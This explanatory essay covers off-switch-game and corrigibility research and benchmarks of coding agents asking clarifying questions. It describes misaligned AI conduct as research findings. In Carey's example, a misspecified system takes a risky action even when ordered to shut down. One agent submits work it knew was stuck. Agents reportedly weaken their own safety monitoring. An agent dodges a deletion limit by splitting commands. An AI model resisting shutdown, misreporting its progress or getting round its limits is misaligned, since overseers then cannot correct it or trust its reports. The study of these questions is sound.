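The players are a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that may help or harm the human. It tries to do what is best for her, but only she knows whether the action is good. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off.

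Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because her decision uses information the robot lacks.

If she decides wrongly 20% of the time, she allows 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = +3. At an error rate of 50%, waiting is worth nothing, because her decisions are no better than chance.

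A confident robot has less to gain from waiting for the human. If the action is good with probability p and the human errs at rate e, acting immediately is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

| Probability that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 20% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
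|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +5 | +3 | 50% |
| 75% | +5 | +7.5 | +5.5 | 25% |
| 90% | +8 | +9 | +7 | 10% |
| 99% | +9.8 | +9.9 | +7.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not show the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, an overconfident robot will ignore a competent adult. Too much doubt is also a problem, because a robot that knows almost nothing about what people want cannot pick a useful action to propose. The problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows.

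Their model of human error generously assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so someone who errs 20% of the time with 10 units at stake would err only 6% of the time with 20. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, but they had nothing of their own to lose. If a user approved every good action and 86% of bad ones, waiting in the first example would be worth only +0.7. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption about stakes and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error.

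### What obedience costs

A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared such a robot with one that acts on its estimate of what the human wants, based on all the orders so far. They proved that if its model of the human is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average, and better unless the human's orders are always the best possible.

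The advantage comes from combining evidence. Suppose a person has a fixed preference between two options but orders the wrong one 20% of the time. A robot that obeys each order is right 80% of the time. A robot that follows the majority of the last three orders is right about 90% of the time, by the same formula as for a majority vote among three checks.

But if the person has changed her mind, this robot will overrule an order she meant. Milli and colleagues studied a related error in simulations where the robot's model left out things the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

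The researchers suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys, say, its first ten orders and calculates each time whether its own estimate would have led it to do the same. Frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something, so it keeps obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err towards obedience.

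### Doubt about the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can make a system's doubt useless. In one example, a risky action is worth +2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and a safe action is worth +1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate the −50 as +54. The faulty system is still unsure which value applies to the risky action, but both +2 and +54 are better than +1. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down.

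The loss of 50 happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the system can gain in all the other cases combined. If the programmers make the system obey every shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of +0.9. This protection fails if the system can avoid the situations where the order works.

The trial period does not reliably catch such mistakes either. Carey imagines a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. When the human chooses the good action during the trial, the system scores its prediction as perfect, and after the trial it performs the bad action.

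Any safeguard can fail if programmers build it wrongly, but safeguards differ in how much the programmers have to get right. An AI that defers to its user because it is unsure what the user wants needs a sound model of everything the user might care about. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* further weakens the original result, which assumes that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that getting her feedback involves no loss. Small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction. In the table above, a robot that is 90% sure gains only one unit by waiting for a perfect human, so it would not ask if asking meant losing two. According to the essay, behaviour close to full deference may still prevent the worst outcomes. This fits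 the example in the table, where even a robot that is 99% sure would gain five units by waiting if the possible loss were 500 instead of 10.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a rational human and free feedback are not enough if the machine knows something the human does not. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

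| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, so asking every time is not the best policy. But if the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of +2. A permission prompt is therefore less useful when it leaves out what the agent knows.

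*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result assumes the machine already tries to serve the human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that always takes priority over the task, so deference doesn't depend on the machine's doubt. It proves that the chance of a safety violation stays bounded even if the system learns its goals imperfectly, but engineers still have to build a system that has those goals.

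These objections mean that a system's doubt is a reliable safeguard only in some situations. It works best when the user knows the answer to the system's question, asking takes little time or effort, and the system is unsure about the thing it is about to get wrong. Questions about a programming task often meet the first two conditions.

### Do coding agents notice what is missing?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model remove much of the detail from the descriptions of 500 real software problems. Another model played a user who had the full description and could answer questions. Requiring agents to ask questions raised their success rate by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened description alone. Claude Sonnet 4, when required to ask, reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full description.

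Without encouragement, the agents almost never asked clarifying questions. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete task descriptions and let the agents decide whether to ask. When told only that it could ask, Sonnet 4 asked needless questions on 8% of the fully described tasks and failed to ask on 44% of the incompletely described ones. Telling it that questions were critical to success reduced these error rates to 3% and 18%. Llama 3.1 70B, told to check that it had all the information it needed, asked questions on 95% of the fully described tasks, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

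Later models still miss many gaps in their instructions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that did not define quick. Agents asked about between 14% and 61% of the gaps, depending on the model and type of task. An agent had to fill every gap to succeed, and even one with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a four-gap task only about 14% of the time.

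When GPT models failed, they mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game. Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged this in its reasoning but submitted its work anyway.

Better programming or more reasoning may not be enough to fix this. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and tested six models. Models that wrote good code were not necessarily good at asking about the missing details. More reasoning made the models' code more accurate but barely helped them recognise ambiguity. Their questions also became much less effective when a problem was missing several details.

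### How much do questions help?

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. The agents were told to question a simulated client before they started programming. A task counted as a success only if the finished software passed every test. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 67% of the tasks.

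Li and colleagues also ran two cheaper models without questions and with the complete requirements. The table compares these results with those of Trinh and colleagues, who gave agents three attempts at each task.

| Test and model | No questions | Could ask | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance jobs, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Freelance jobs, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 39% | 91% |
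| Database tasks, GPT-5.4 | Near zero | 17% | 86% |
| Programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 9% | 69% |
| Programming tasks, GPT-5.4 | Near zero | 1% | 67% |

Asking questions made a large difference on the freelance jobs. If a working program is worth $4,000 and a failed one nothing, the 43 percentage points that questions added to Luna's success rate are worth an average of $1,720 per job, far more than the time a client spends answering a few questions. The agents could have gained more by asking further questions before they began programming. At that point they had fully learned, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

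Asking questions would probably bring smaller gains than these in everyday work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never complete without asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that their shortened descriptions contained less technical detail than naturally incomplete ones.

The simulated users were also unusually helpful but still made mistakes. In the freelance test, a second model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent 561 of 4,418 back for revision, and about 300 of those were wrong. Revision corrected 46% of the 561 and introduced errors into 3%. A real client's wrong answer would usually go straight to the agent.

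### Needless questions

Between 43% and 74% of the questions in Trinh and colleagues' tests did not address any of the planned gaps. On programming tasks, about three in four of Opus 4.6's questions were irrelevant. These figures may be slightly unfair to the models, because sensible questions about anything the researchers had not planned also counted as irrelevant. Still, a user who gets many pointless questions may stop reading them carefully, and many agents asking at once can overload the people who answer, as Waymo's cars did.

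The off-switch game suggests that a question is useful if the answer could change what the system does. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a version of this test to programming. It writes programs for the different possible answers, runs them and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. With each of the four agents tested on Fang and colleagues' problems, it achieved the best balance between asking the important questions and avoiding needless ones.

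Agents can also look for an answer before asking. Sonnet 4 explored the existing code first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask questions, asked six and gained only slightly more information. Some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code.

Training can improve an agent's judgement too. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A larger deduction would raise that threshold, so the model would ask fewer needless questions but miss more gaps. They also gave a bonus for finding more of the gaps. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer needless questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks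 also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

The timing of an agent's questions also matters. When Li and colleagues let agents alternate between asking and programming, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. Exploring before asking also seems to help, since Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had just the task description. Agents in the freelance test could inspect the client's files before they asked, so both results favour looking first, then asking, and only then writing code.

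### Instructions that agents misread

An instruction can look complete and still be unclear. Fang and colleagues give the example "Output the square of A + B". If A is 2 and B is 3, the answer is 25 if the sum is squared and 7 if only A is squared. An agent that sees only one reading has no reason to ask for clarification. Of the gaps that Trinh and colleagues created, 42% were missing facts, 36% were requests with several valid readings and 22% were contradictions.

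In ordinary programming, a wrong guess usually produces a program that fails its tests, but the consequences can be worse if an agent can change other systems. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Telling an agent what it may touch can prevent such failures without anyone having to answer a question. This helped Claude Code a great deal on maintenance tasks. But users cannot foresee every ambiguity, and even Knight and Leveson's corrected specification apparently still had some, so an agent still needs to recognise those that remain.

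### Are vague rules harder to exploit?

A precise rule can be easier to get around than a vague one. If a company forbids its agents to delete more than 100 files with one command, an agent can delete 1,000 files with ten commands and still comply. A rule against deleting "anything the user might miss" has no number to work around. The suspected magnet effect in financial markets has a similar cause, since traders who know the exact limit can sell before prices reach it.

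But a vague rule also leaves room for a convenient interpretation, and someone has to judge each case. Two experiments on AI models suggest vagueness can be the bigger problem. Longer reasoning did little to protect OpenAI's models where the content rules were unclear, and Claude Code's permission checker missed far fewer unauthorised actions when requests stated the permitted scope.

Neither experiment tests this directly, because neither compared a vague rule with a precise one that had a loophole. The scope statements in the second experiment came from the answer key, so they had no gaps to exploit. A request can also combine the two kinds of rule by setting exact limits on the files and systems the agent may touch and stating a general purpose for cases those limits do not cover. If an action is within the limits but seems to defeat the purpose, the agent can ask a specific question about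 it.
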